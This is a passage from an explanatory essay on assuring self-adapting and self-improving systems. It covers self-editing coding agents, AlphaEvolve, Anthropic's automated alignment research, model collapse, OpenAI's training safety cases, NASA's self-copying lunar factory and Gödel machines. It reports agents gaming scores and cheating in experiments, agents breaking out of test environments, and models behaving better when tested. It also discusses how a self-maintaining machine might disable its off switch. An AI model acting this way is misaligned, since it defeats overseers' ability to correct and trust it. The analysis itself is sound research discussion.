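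How likely a network that passes the tests is to be safe depends on the share of candidates that are safe, as well as on the tests. Suppose the simulations pass every safe network and catch 99 per cent of the dangerous ones. If one candidate in ten is safe, about 8 per cent of the networks that pass are dangerous. If only one in a hundred is safe, about half are. A manager that tries more radical changes may generate a smaller share of safe candidates, so it could install more dangerous networks even though its tests are as good as before.

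Diemert and Weber do not count learning itself as a criterion. If a learning program only chooses among ten settings that are safe everywhere, the adaptation is still Type I, because the worst it can do is choose a slow or inefficient one. Learning in service therefore doesn't always defeat an assurance argument. What matters is whether the learner can create new options. Diemert and Weber say they have tried the classification only on the imaginary heater, and that for a real one they would probably recommend the separate monitor of Type 0. They developed the other types for machines where such a monitor isn't feasible or is itself subject to adaptation.

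### Models kept up to date in service

To test an option in service, a managing system needs a model of the machine and its surroundings that is kept up to date as both change. *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Cheng, Eder and colleagues, 2015) describes two kinds of link between a model and a running system. In a descriptive link, a change in the system updates the model, so software can analyse the model instead of the machine. In a prescriptive link, a change to the model alters the system.

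Some checks are easier in service than at the design stage because more is known by then. Suppose the heater's designers must consider 30 water temperatures, 20 flow rates and ten settings, or 6,000 combinations. In service, the manager can measure the temperature and flow, leaving only the ten settings to check. Cheng and colleagues add that the requirements must hold before, during and after each adaptation, so the change itself needs assurance as well as its result. The AWS record failed during such a change, although nothing in the company's account suggests that either plan was faulty in itself.

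Even these fewer options can be too many to check in time, so some systems use machine learning to narrow them down. *On the Impact of Applying Machine Learning in the Decision-Making of Self-Adaptive Systems* (Gheibi, Weyns and Quin, 2021) studies a network of connected devices that had to choose settings with little data loss. The system uses a linear regression, a simple learned formula, to predict the loss for every setting, and discards the worst. A verifier then simulates the remaining settings many times and selects the best. Because the formula can be wrong, the paper also calculates how much this could weaken the verifier's guarantee.

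Their starting point is a standard bound on how far a formula's average squared error in use can differ from its error on the training examples. With a confidence of at least 1 − η, the difference is at most

δ = R√([d(ln(2m/d) + 1) − ln(η/4)]/m),

where R is the range of possible squared errors, m is the number of examples, and d is the number of inputs plus one. With ten inputs, 1,000 examples and 95 per cent confidence, δ is 27 per cent of R, which is too loose to be of much use. With 100,000 examples it drops to 3.5 per cent. The verifier's simulations add an error of their own, and the two confidence levels multiply, so two 95 per cent guarantees together give about 90 per cent.

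The bound assumes that the examples are independent and that future cases come from the same fixed distribution. Learning components can change that distribution even if the outside world stays the same. Kephart and Chess noted that when many components learn at once, each one's environment consists largely of others that are also changing. They knew of no guarantee that such a group would become stable, and experiments had already shown instability.

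### Safety cases that change in service

A safety case for an adapting machine can go out of date, so researchers have tried to let software maintain it. Diemert and Weber describe two earlier attempts. In ENTRUST, engineers write part of the case in advance, and the managing system fills in the rest with evidence it generates in service. Radu Calinescu and colleagues demonstrated it on an underwater vehicle and a stock-trading platform. AC-ROS makes the safety case part of the control loop. Software on a small four-wheeled robot keeps checking measurements against the claims in the case, and if the case no longer holds, the robot switches to another mode from a list that engineers prepared.

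The 2025 framework from Abeywickrama and colleagues would extend this to updates and repairs. Each claim could carry a confidence score and would be reopened if the score fell below a threshold such as 0.95. After a change, software would use the links between each claim and its evidence to sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. It would then repeat the easy checks automatically and leave the difficult or high-stakes ones to people. The researchers have built the part that rewrites the argument whenever the nuclear inspection robot's formal requirements or the results of a probability-checking program change. Engineers still have to link the results of a second checking program by hand.

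This could save a lot of work, since maintaining safety cases is mostly manual, expensive and prone to error. But an argument rewritten by software can still rest on false premises. If the heater's only thermometer reads 8 °C too low, water at 92 °C appears to be at 84 °C. The model, the warning signs and the updated safety case would then all indicate that the heater is safe. Adding a second thermometer of a different design would help more than updating the safety case faster.

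### What these methods keep fixed

All of these methods let part of a system change by holding other parts still. Three things stay fixed:

- The goals. A person chose the three copies of the checkout program and the limit of 90 °C, and no step in the loop revises them.
- The permitted adaptations. In Types I and II this is a list. In Type III it is a test that every new network has to pass.
- The adaptation manager. Its measurements and settings change, but the program that analyses, plans and approves changes does not rewrite itself.

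Engineers do revise all three, as AWS did after the outage, but from outside the loop. Ellen's first question in the 2024 exchange was whether today's methods match the way a self-maintaining system would control its own components. The loop matches well, since such a system would also have to monitor, analyse, plan and execute. The fixed parts match only if the system's designers can prevent its learning and repairs from changing them.

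The separation between the manager and the managed element may be hard to keep. Kephart and Chess thought it might eventually "melt away", leaving components with clearly defined external behaviour but few constraints on their internal structure. If the water heater's manager could rewrite its own simulations, it might remove the one emergency that a dangerous network would have failed, allowing that network to pass.

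## AI systems that help write and train their successors

The water heater's manager was safe only as long as it could not rewrite its own tests. AI developers are now testing how much of itself an AI system can be allowed to rewrite. Some systems edit part of their own code, some speed up the programs that train them, and some run experiments on how to train later models. None of them designs and trains its own successor without people, a process called recursive self-improvement (RSI). Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI as writing that "fully autonomous RSI is not happening today". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, also places RSI in the future, though possibly sooner than most institutions are ready for.

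### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that edits its own source code and then tests the result. The program is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that would change itself only after proving the change beneficial. Zhang, Hu and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice, so they rely on tests.

The program is a coding agent. It consists of a language model and the ordinary code that lets the model read, run and edit files. It improves by repeating four steps:

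1. Choose a parent. The system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions. High scorers with few descendants have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
2. Self-edit. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes one new feature and writes it into its code, which produces a new agent.
3. Test. The new agent tries 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it tries 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to 200 in total.
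4. Archive. The system keeps every new agent that runs and can still edit code, even one that scores worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test that asks for repairs to real software. The first agent had solved 20 per cent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Chance can move a score of 50 per cent on 200 tasks by about seven points either way, so luck does not explain the gain on SWE-bench. The new code also helped a language model that had played no part in the search, raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19 to 59.5 per cent. (Leading models have since come close to the maximum on SWE-bench, according to Anthropic.)

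Later agents had practical improvements, such as the ability to view a file line by line, or to try a task several times and have a second model pick the best attempt. Keeping weak agents also helped, since two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their own parents. When Zhang and colleagues ran the system without the archive of earlier agents, one bad edit made every later improvement harder. When they let only the original agent make the edits, progress soon tapered off.

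The language model's weights, the rules for keeping agents and choosing parents, and the tests all stayed fixed. The agents ran in isolated environments with time limits. The design therefore resembles Type III of the water-heater classification, where the manager may install anything that passes a set test, and it depends on the test in the same way. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, the loop could amplify misalignment over successive generations. In one side experiment, an agent improved its score without doing the task the score was supposed to measure.

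Later researchers have let systems modify more of themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. Anyone arguing that such a system can be trusted would have fewer fixed parts to base the argument on.

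### AlphaEvolve in Google's data centres

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to improve programs. An engineer supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores each candidate. The models propose edits, and only the highest-ranked correct programs are kept for further editing, as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection, with the evaluator's scores as the measure of fitness.

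Google has used AlphaEvolve on its own computers. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists uses in data-centre scheduling, matrix multiplication, circuit design and compiler-generated code. The white paper by Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind gives the company's own figures:

| What changed | Reported gain | How Google checked it |
|---|---|---|
| The rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centres | 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity recovered | Simulations with past workloads, a test on more recent ones, then measurements in service |
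| How chips divide up large matrix multiplications when training Gemini, Google's language model | 23% faster on average, and 1% less training time for Gemini | Timing on real chips, with input sizes held back from the search |
| Compiler-generated code for part of a language model | 32% faster | Comparison with the old code on random inputs, then confirmation by experts for all inputs |
| An arithmetic circuit for a coming Google chip | Unnecessary bits removed | Chip designers confirmed that the circuit still did the same job |

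The premise of defined error holds very well for the last three changes, because the old code or circuit gives the right answer and the new one has to give the same answer more efficiently. The scheduling rule has no single right answer, so Google had to measure whether it worked better. The rule was also short, readable code that engineers could inspect, and remove if it caused trouble.

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so Gemini has helped speed up Gemini's training. But a 1 per cent reduction in training time does not show that each improvement leads to further ones. A person also still set up each problem and its evaluator.

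### Code and research at Anthropic

At Anthropic, AI systems do a much larger share of the work. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic counts the lines in production that it can trace to Claude. It considers the figure conservative because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools.

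The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with AI as they would without it, which the company suspects is also too high.

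Claude has also become better at open-ended problems, which have no clear specification. In May 2026, 76 per cent of its coding sessions on these problems succeeded, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counts as a success if a Claude model judges that Claude clearly did what the user asked without needing correction. The success rate therefore depends partly on the judgement of the same kind of system that is being assessed.

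People at Anthropic still choose the goals, decide which results to trust and review code. Claude is strongest once somebody has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI and asks it to make the program faster without failing the correctness checks. The average speed-up rose from about three times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. The ability to choose a direction is harder to measure. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked its models for a better next step. Its best model beat the human choice 64 per cent of the time, according to a Claude judge that was shown how the session ended. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won about 20 per cent of the time.

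Human review has meanwhile become a bottleneck, so an automated Claude reviewer now also reads every proposed change. Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. But Anthropic describes those bugs as mistakes its engineers had missed, and Claude may be worse at finding mistakes in code that Claude wrote, for the same reason that the students' programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed on the same inputs. Anthropic could test this by planting known bugs in human-written and Claude-written code and comparing how many the reviewer catches in each.

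### Automated research on alignment failures

If AI systems can speed up AI development, they might also speed up AI safety research, which would support the optimists in the 2024 exchange. On 28 August 2026, Anthropic published *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures*, a summary of a study on this. The researchers' own post has a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The researchers gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 one type of failure at a time and asked them to train it out of another model.

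Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad* (2026) lists the ten types of unwanted behavior: flattering the user, giving in to attempts to bypass the rules, obeying instructions hidden in other text, seeking power, deceiving, making up facts, social bias, violating privacy, gaming the reward, and hiding uncertainty. An agent read the literature, proposed a method, produced training data, and trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A second agent checked the code for cheating, and a separate evaluator returned the scores. The cycle could repeat for up to 48 hours.

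The main measure was the share of the gap a method closed between the model's first score and a perfect score. A method that lifts a model from 60 to 90 out of 100 has closed 75 per cent of the gap. The best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent, depending on the failure. They also helped on a benchmark that the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In longer automated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, they helped in nearly all the combinations tested.

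For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research each worked for up to eight hours, and together they submitted 30 methods. The best automated methods did better than theirs. On deception, the automated methods closed 85 per cent of the gap, while the human methods closed 20 per cent, according to Clubic's *Anthropic montre comment une IA peut désormais améliorer d'autres IA*.

The comparison favored the agents, though, as the researchers point out. The people could not revise a method after submitting it, while the agents tried many and kept the best. Picking the best of many also inflates the top score through luck. If all methods are equally good and chance moves each score by about 3 points (one standard deviation), the best of 50 will look nearly 7 points better than it is, and the best of three about 2.5. Luck on that scale could not explain a 65-point difference on deception,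 but learning from each attempt might explain a large part of it.

In a test closer to normal production, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. Its best solution closed 65 per cent of the gap in an automated audit of all ten failures, against 72 per cent for the finished commercial model. The result covers only what the audit measures. An earlier Anthropic experiment, from April 2026, is a reason for caution. Agents recovered 97 per cent of the performance lost when a weak model supervises a stronger one, while two human researchers recovered 23 per cent. When Anthropic tried the winning method on a production model, it gained half a point, which was not statistically significant (The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*).

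Chen and colleagues chose problems with public benchmarks partly because these are safer to automate. The agent has to improve an objective score rather than convince a fallible person that its fix works. A later check still found cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs (2.4 per cent), including agents that resubmitted the same method to benefit from random variation in the scores. Such a check might not be possible for an alignment problem without a benchmark.

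### Model weights in service

As far as is publicly known, no frontier model updates its own weights while deployed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes separate stages for research, internal use and public release, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Some smaller models come closer to continuous learning. In 2025, Cursor, which makes software for programmers, described how it retrained its autocomplete model on users' reactions and released new versions several times a day.

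An AI agent that writes its own tools or keeps notes from earlier work can change its behaviour even if its weights stay the same. To use control methods that assume a fixed system, engineers would have to record those tools and notes as well as the weights. Most of the learning, however, takes place between versions, as each model helps to write the code, produce the data and grade the answers for the next. Anthropic worries that rare misalignment in today's models could compound as those models help build their successors. Researchers can partly test whether small errors grow from one model to the next.

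### Model collapse

Model collapse is the decline that can occur when generative models train on the output of earlier models. Suppose a model estimates the average height of adults in a town from the heights of n real people, then generates n artificial heights around that estimate. The next model trains only on the artificial heights, and so on. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that every model uses the true spread of heights, σ.

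Each model misjudges the average of its examples' source by a random amount with variance σ²/n. No later model sees a real person, so nothing pulls the estimate back, and the errors add up. After t generations, the expected squared error is

tσ²/n.

If σ is 10 cm and n is 100, the typical error is 1 cm in the first generation, 5 cm in the 25th and 10 cm in the 100th.

Now suppose that each model trains on the original data and everything that earlier models generated. By generation t the pool contains t equal batches, so the newest batch has a weight of only 1/t, and so does its error. The expected squared error becomes

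(σ²/n)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²),

which never exceeds (σ²/n)(π²/6), or about 1.64σ²/n. The typical error stays below 1.3 cm however many generations follow.

Real models also have to learn the spread of their data, and rare cases disappear first. If one person in 1,000 has a trait, a random sample of 1,000 people has a 37 per cent chance of including nobody with it. A model trained on a sample without the trait will never generate it if the model can only reproduce what was in that sample.

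Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained the next model on its output, and continued for several generations. The text got worse. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept 10 per cent of the original data in every generation, the decline was minor.

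In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a result like the one for heights for linear regression, a standard way of fitting a formula to data. With d inputs, T new examples per generation and noise of variance σ², the expected error after t generations is

σ²d/(T − d − 1) × t

if each generation replaces the data. If the data accumulate, the error is at most the same fraction times π²/6. They then trained small language models on children's stories, and other models on images and on the shapes of molecules. Performance declined when new data replaced the old and did not when the old data stayed.

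If all the data is kept, the hundredth model trains on 100 times as much data as the first. *Collapse or Thrive?* (2025), by Joshua Kazdan and colleagues, examined a method that takes less computation, in which each model trains on a fixed-size sample from the growing pool, and performance declined slowly. Adding new real data gives stronger protection. If a share a of each generation's examples comes from new measurements of real people, the squared error in the height example levels off at (σ²/n)/(1 − (1 − a)²). When a is one-tenth, the typical error levels off at 2.3 cm.

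Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues reached a less comforting conclusion in *Strong Model Collapse* (2025). In their regression models, even a small fixed share of synthetic data, such as 1 per cent, can stop a larger training set from improving the result. This doesn't contradict the earlier findings, because Dohmatob and colleagues use "collapse" to mean that the error stops falling as the training set grows, whereas in the other experiments the error kept growing from one generation to the next.

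These results count against the claim that small errors must compound, but the limit of π²/6 depends on the errors being random. Suppose every model also generates people who are, on average, half a centimetre taller than those in its training data. If new data replace the old, the hundredth model's average is almost 50 cm too high. If the data accumulate, the error is only about 2 cm, but it keeps growing, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … has no upper limit. If one-tenth of the data added each time are fresh real data, the error levels off at 4.5 cm. A consistent preference that each model passes on to its successor would behave more like this bias than like random noise.

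Checking the data can also help. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2025), Yunzhen Feng and colleagues used a verifier to select generated training examples for a mathematical task and for news summaries. Even imperfect verifiers could prevent collapse, but like von Neumann's voters, they have to be good enough. Developers can keep real text and test answers for centuries, but they have a much poorer record of what people would want from a system more capable than themselves. None of these experiments measured whether goals drift.

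### Safety cases for training

Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports that in 2026 AI agents repeatedly acted outside their permitted scope, in some cases breaking out of test environments and into other organisations. On 28 September OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its actions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says these documents should ideally amount to safety cases. It calls this an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

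*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties safety cases to the decision to deploy a system. OpenAI's guidelines apply safety cases earlier, to the training run. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (The Indian Express) notes that the guidelines do not cover deployment.

The technical part has to show that training is unlikely to produce a misaligned model, and that the developer can contain and stop one if it appears. The developer therefore has to check that the tasks and the graders (the programs that score the model's actions) do not reward cheating. It also has to measure alignment in ways that still work if the model recognises a test, because the model could behave better during tests and the evidence would then be unrepresentative. Finally, it has to set thresholds for blocking the run.

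The operational part of the safety case has to show that people can block a training run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each case, and that any one of them could veto the run. The leaders responsible for training would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. The guidelines also call for written dissent, a full list of the remaining risks, and the ability to pause a run or return to an earlier version.

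After an incident, the developer has to find the root cause and trace every later use of the misaligned model, such as generating data or grading other models. This is configuration control for a family of models. Suppose a model turns out to be deceptive after it has graded two successors' answers during training. The developer needs good records to know which models to distrust and to retrain the successors from their last versions before the grading.

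Under these guidelines, people review the argument before a run continues, whereas software updates dynamic safety cases while the system is in service. This restores some of the human oversight that continuous change removes, as long as the reviewers can still understand the evidence. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought full adoption would put the industry far ahead of where it was, but doubted that the complete list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He was wary of the reliance on listing risks, a worry similar to Ellen's about failures that nobody has thought of. He also wanted an attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even if something prevented it.

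By November OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and that the new requirements were slowing its releases. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, then proposed requiring all developers to show adequate safeguards before a model crosses each set threshold of capability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they also argued that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. This argument, from the leaders of a company that builds such systems, contradicts the hope that a more intelligent AI would be easier to control. They did not say who would enforce the thresholds. They suggested basing them partly on how well a model predicts text, but OpenAI's published figures for this measure come from its own internal code, and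 outsiders cannot verify them.

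## NASA's design for a factory that makes its own parts

The AI systems that now help train their successors run on hardware that people make, install and repair. In the summer of 1980, a NASA study team worked out what it would take for machines to do all of that themselves. The team's design for a factory on the Moon, published in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), is still one of the most detailed engineering studies of self-maintaining hardware. The team concluded that such a factory could in principle make everything it needed, but that importing some parts from Earth might be more practical at first.

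### Von Neumann's self-copying machine

The team started from the work of John von Neumann, who also studied circuits made of unreliable parts. Some people had argued that no machine could copy itself. It would have to contain a complete description of itself, the description would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end. Von Neumann avoided this problem by using one description in two ways. His machine has four parts:

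- The description is a tape that specifies the other three parts.
- The builder reads a tape and makes whatever it specifies.
- The copier duplicates a tape without interpreting it.
- The controller runs the builder and the copier in the right order.

The controller first has the builder read the tape and make a new builder, copier and controller. It then has the copier duplicate the tape, puts the duplicate into the new machine and switches that machine on. The tape doesn't need to contain a description of itself, because the copier reproduces it as a photocopier reproduces a page. Living cells use DNA in much the same way, both as instructions for making proteins and as a text to copy. Error-correcting codes can protect the tape, but they don't prevent or fix the builder's assembly errors.

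How much a self-copying machine achieves depends on what its surroundings supply. The lunar factory would have to start from soil, while von Neumann's first version of the machine moved about in a "sea" of finished parts. The team's extreme example was a row of robots, each complete except for one fuse, in which the first robot could "reproduce" by plugging a fuse into its neighbour.

### The factory on the Moon

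The team chose a "seed" of 100 tonnes, very roughly what four Apollo missions could land, and assumed that it could make another 100 tonnes of its own machinery in a working year. It then estimated the mass of each part:

| Part of the seed | What it does | Mass in tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Paving robots and radio beacons | Melt soil into a floor; guide the mobile robots | 13 |
| Mining robots | Dig and haul soil, bury waste, tow other machines | 4.4 |
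| Chemical plant | Extracts metals and other materials from the soil | 15.3–76.4 |
| Fabrication plant | Casts parts and finishes them with lasers | 0.1–20.4 |
| Assembly robots, warehouse and vehicles | Store parts and fit them together | 2.1–3.2 |
| Mobile assembly and repair robots | Install new machines and repair old ones | 4 |
| Central computer | Schedules production, inspection and repair | 2.2 |
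| Solar canopy | Supplies electricity | 22 |

The total is between 63 and 146 tonnes, so 100 was a reasonable guess. The lower figure leaves out 3 tonnes that the team listed separately for making electronics.

The robots would need a year to unpack the seed and set it up. After that the machinery would double every working year, reaching the equivalent of 512 seeds after ten working years (about 20 calendar years). The team proposed to work up to this in four stages on Earth. In the first, a robot arm would build a copy of itself from supplied parts, and the copy would have to pass a "Fertility Test" by building another. In later stages, the machines would start with only bars and sheets of metal, and finally with only ores and soil. No machine has yet passed the last stage.

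### How the factory would find and repair faults

In the team's design, the assembly plant inspects each group of parts before a robot installs it. Mobile robots do the repairs, and mining robots can rescue a stranded machine. Stores of materials and parts between the plants let one plant keep working while another is down. The computer sits partly underground, where radiation and small meteorites are less likely to damage it.

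The team also drew on theoretical work about how a machine could recognise its own faults. A machine can store a description of its design, inspect its actual structure and look for differences. For example, a Boeing 737 that could do this would have detected the missing bolts in its door plug. Any difference from the stored design counts as an error, as long as that design is correct.

Later theorists showed that a machine could copy itself by inspection alone, without a stored description. But the copy would inherit the original's wear and damage along with any improvements, much as a learning program mixes faults with what it has learned. To keep only the improvements, a self-learning factory would have to write them into the stored design, and from then on it would check its parts against a reference it had written itself.

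Freitas and Gilbreath also record the team's concern that a fully automatic lunar factory might be inefficient or uneconomical without a few people on site to deal with unforeseen problems.

### Closure

A system's closure is the share of its matter, parts, energy and information that it can supply itself. For each item, an engineer has to ask whether the factory can make it at all, make enough of it, and make it fast enough.

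Each new machine contains parts that may need further machines to make them. A lathe needs bearings, bearings need a grinder, and the grinder needs abrasive wheels. Suppose each kind of part requires, on average, r new kinds of part in the machines that make it. A design that starts with 1,000 kinds then ends with 1,000/(1 − r), which is 2,000 if r is 0.5 and 10,000 if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the list never ends. The team argued that the list does end, because the world economy makes all its own machines. But that economy includes billions of people, and the team wrote that the minimum size of a self-sufficient "machine economy" was unknown.

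The rarer an element is in lunar soil, the more soil a factory must process to get it. Lunar soil contains about 14 parts per million of copper. If a factory recovers 93 per cent of it and its products are 0.1 per cent copper, it must process 75 kg of soil for each kilogram of product. The design uses aluminium wire, and aluminium is more than 4,000 times as common as copper. The lunar factory would use only 18 elements and could get all of them from 45 kg of soil per kilogram of product. A factory that used the same 84 elements as American industry would need 2,984 kg. Either factory could get over 90 per cent of its material from 14 kg of soil or less, so most of the soil is needed only for the last few per cent.

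The amount of information needed turned out to be a smaller problem. The team estimated that the instructions for copying the factory would take up at most about 10¹² bits, or 125 gigabytes, which now fits on a cheap memory stick. But information closure also covers control, so a factory that took orders from operators on Earth would still depend on people, even if it made all its own parts.

The team cited earlier studies of space factories that did not copy themselves, which put closure at 90 to 96 per cent. It called the remaining imports "vitamin parts" and named microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments as likely examples, because they are light but hard to make. The National Space Society gives similar figures for a factory that would build solar-power satellites, where about 4,400 of the 100,000 tonnes of yearly output would come from Earth. *Bootstrapping Space Industry*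 (2017) proposes moving towards full closure in stages. People would land as little as 12 tonnes of equipment over about 20 years and operate it remotely at first.

### What the missing 5 per cent can stop

Closure measured by mass can overstate a factory's independence. Suppose a 100-tonne factory makes 95 tonnes of each copy and imports the other 5, including all 10,000 processors. If the supplier stops delivering, the factory can still make 95 tonnes of furnaces, robots and solar panels, but none of them will run. The supplier would have just as much power at 99 per cent closure if the processors were in the remaining 1 per cent. The demand for imports also rises as the number of factories grows. If 512 factories at 95 per cent closure each built a copy, they would need to import 2,560 tonnes in total.

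Refusing to supply parts stops new copies at once but existing factories only slowly. If 5 per cent of the processors fail each year and a factory can run with 80 per cent of them, it will last a little over four years. A stock of 2,000 spares would keep it running for four more. Whether the correction is timely depends on how much harm the factory could do in those eight years.

### Automated maintenance and production today

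Current machinery is much further from closure than the lunar design. Technicians still do most of the physical work in data centres, such as replacing servers, disks and cables. Robots have fetched tapes there for decades, and in 2024 Microsoft researchers described early work on robots that clean and reseat the optical modules connecting servers.

Some hardware can run without maintenance for a while. From 2018 to 2020, Microsoft kept 864 servers in a sealed steel cylinder on the seabed off Orkney. It reported a failure rate one-eighth of the rate for servers on land, and suspected that the nitrogen atmosphere and the absence of people bumping into things had helped. But nothing in the cylinder could replace a failed server, and a crew had to raise the cylinder at the end.

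Chip plants are among the most automated factories. Vehicles on overhead rails carry sealed boxes of silicon wafers between machines, and a wafer can go through more than a thousand steps over about three months with hardly anyone touching it. People still install and service the machines and find the cause when too many chips fail.

The plant also depends on a long chain of suppliers. Nvidia designs its AI processors, and TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. TSMC prints the finest patterns with machines from ASML in the Netherlands, which gets the mirrors from Zeiss and the lasers from Trumpf, both in Germany. The memory comes mainly from companies in South Korea and the United States. One of ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines has about 100,000 parts and weighs around 180 tonnes, more than NASA's entire seed. (A lunar factory could manage with older kinds of chip, which need much lighter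 equipment.)

Factories on Earth can depend on small quantities of material as much as one on the Moon would. Silicon for chips is melted in crucibles made of very pure quartz, much of which comes from around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Hurricane Helene stopped the mines there in September 2024. They reopened within weeks because people repaired the roads and power lines.

Some machines already help make other machines. The Japanese company Fanuc uses robots to help build robots, and the RepRap, an open-source 3D printer, prints many of its own plastic parts. But Fanuc buys its metal and chips, and a RepRap's owner must buy the motors and electronics and assemble the printer.

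### Suppliers and off switches

An outside supplier can refuse to deliver parts, and it can inspect and test the ones it delivers. It could also make and check replacements for a learning machine's safety monitor and backup, which the machine needs someone else to do. But testing a processor does not reveal what programs it will later run.

A supplier could also lose its power over the factory well before closure reaches 100 per cent. The factory might build up a large stock of parts, find another seller, or learn to make a slow processor that is good enough. Once it can make everything it needs, it can copy itself without any outsider's agreement.

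The NASA team considered several other controls. The factory's instructions could stop the copying after a set number of generations, or a radio signal from Earth could cut the power. A company could sell a "mule" factory that lacked a program or process needed for copying, though the team expected a black market in "bootstrap kits" that would supply the missing part.

All of these controls rely on something inside the machine, or missing from it, that the machine might be able to change. The team therefore asked how sophisticated a machine would have to be to find and disable its own off switch. It concluded that the machine would at least have to be able to form new concepts, inspect itself, write its own programs and rebuild itself, but it did not establish whether these four abilities would be enough. A self-maintaining machine needs to inspect and rebuild itself to carry out repairs,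 so better maintenance brings it closer to being able to remove the switch. A supplier's refusal isn't part of the machine, so the machine can't remove it through repairs and would have to replace the supplier.

### Variation that exact copying does not remove

A factory can preserve a drawing perfectly and still make parts that don't match it. Suppose an older lathe makes the guide screw for each new lathe, and each generation adds a random error of 2 micrometres. The errors build up as in the model collapse example, and after 100 generations the typical error is 20 micrometres.

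Engineers already know how to prevent this. If the factory measures every screw against a standard and scraps any that are off by more than 5 micrometres, the error stays within 5 micrometres however many generations follow. The standard can wear out too, but the factory can make a new one. Since 1983 the metre has been defined as the distance light travels in a fixed time, so a machine with a good clock and a laser could reproduce it without a reference object from Earth.

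Tools can even make parts more accurate than themselves, so machines are not limited to making worse machines. Nineteenth-century toolmakers produced flat metal plates by grinding three of them against each other in pairs. Two plates can fit together perfectly without being flat if one bulges as much as the other is hollow. But if three plates have bulges a, b and c, with a hollow counted as a negative bulge, and every pair fits, then a + b = 0, b + c = 0 and a + c = 0, so all three must be zero.

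These methods control only the properties that somebody measures. A screw can have the right length but contain an impurity that makes it crack after ten years. Some of Google's processors had defects that the factory tests had missed. Ellen's argument about selection among components relies on differences that escape correction like this. When a part fails for a new reason, people find the cause and add a test for it. A factory that maintained itself would have to do the same with sensors it had made itself, and those sensors could have the same defect as the parts they were testing.

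## Programs that must prove a change safe before making it

Tests and measurements find only the kinds of fault that somebody looks for, but a mathematical proof can cover every input a program might receive, including those nobody thought of. Some researchers have therefore proposed requiring a self-modifying machine to prove that a change is acceptable before making it. If this worked, the machine could rewrite nearly all of itself and people would still have reason to trust it.

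### The Gödel machine

The best-known design comes from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*. The Darwin Gödel Machine takes its name from this theoretical design. Schmidhuber's machine starts with a program that acts on the world and a second program that searches for proofs. The proof searcher takes certain statements, called axioms, as given. They describe the hardware, the machine's own initial software, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function that scores the machine's future. It works like this:

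1. The searcher generates a possible rewrite of the software, together with an attempted proof.
2. The proof has to show that making this rewrite now leads to a higher expected score than leaving the software alone.
3. Every line of the proof must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule.
4. Once a proof is complete, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the software.

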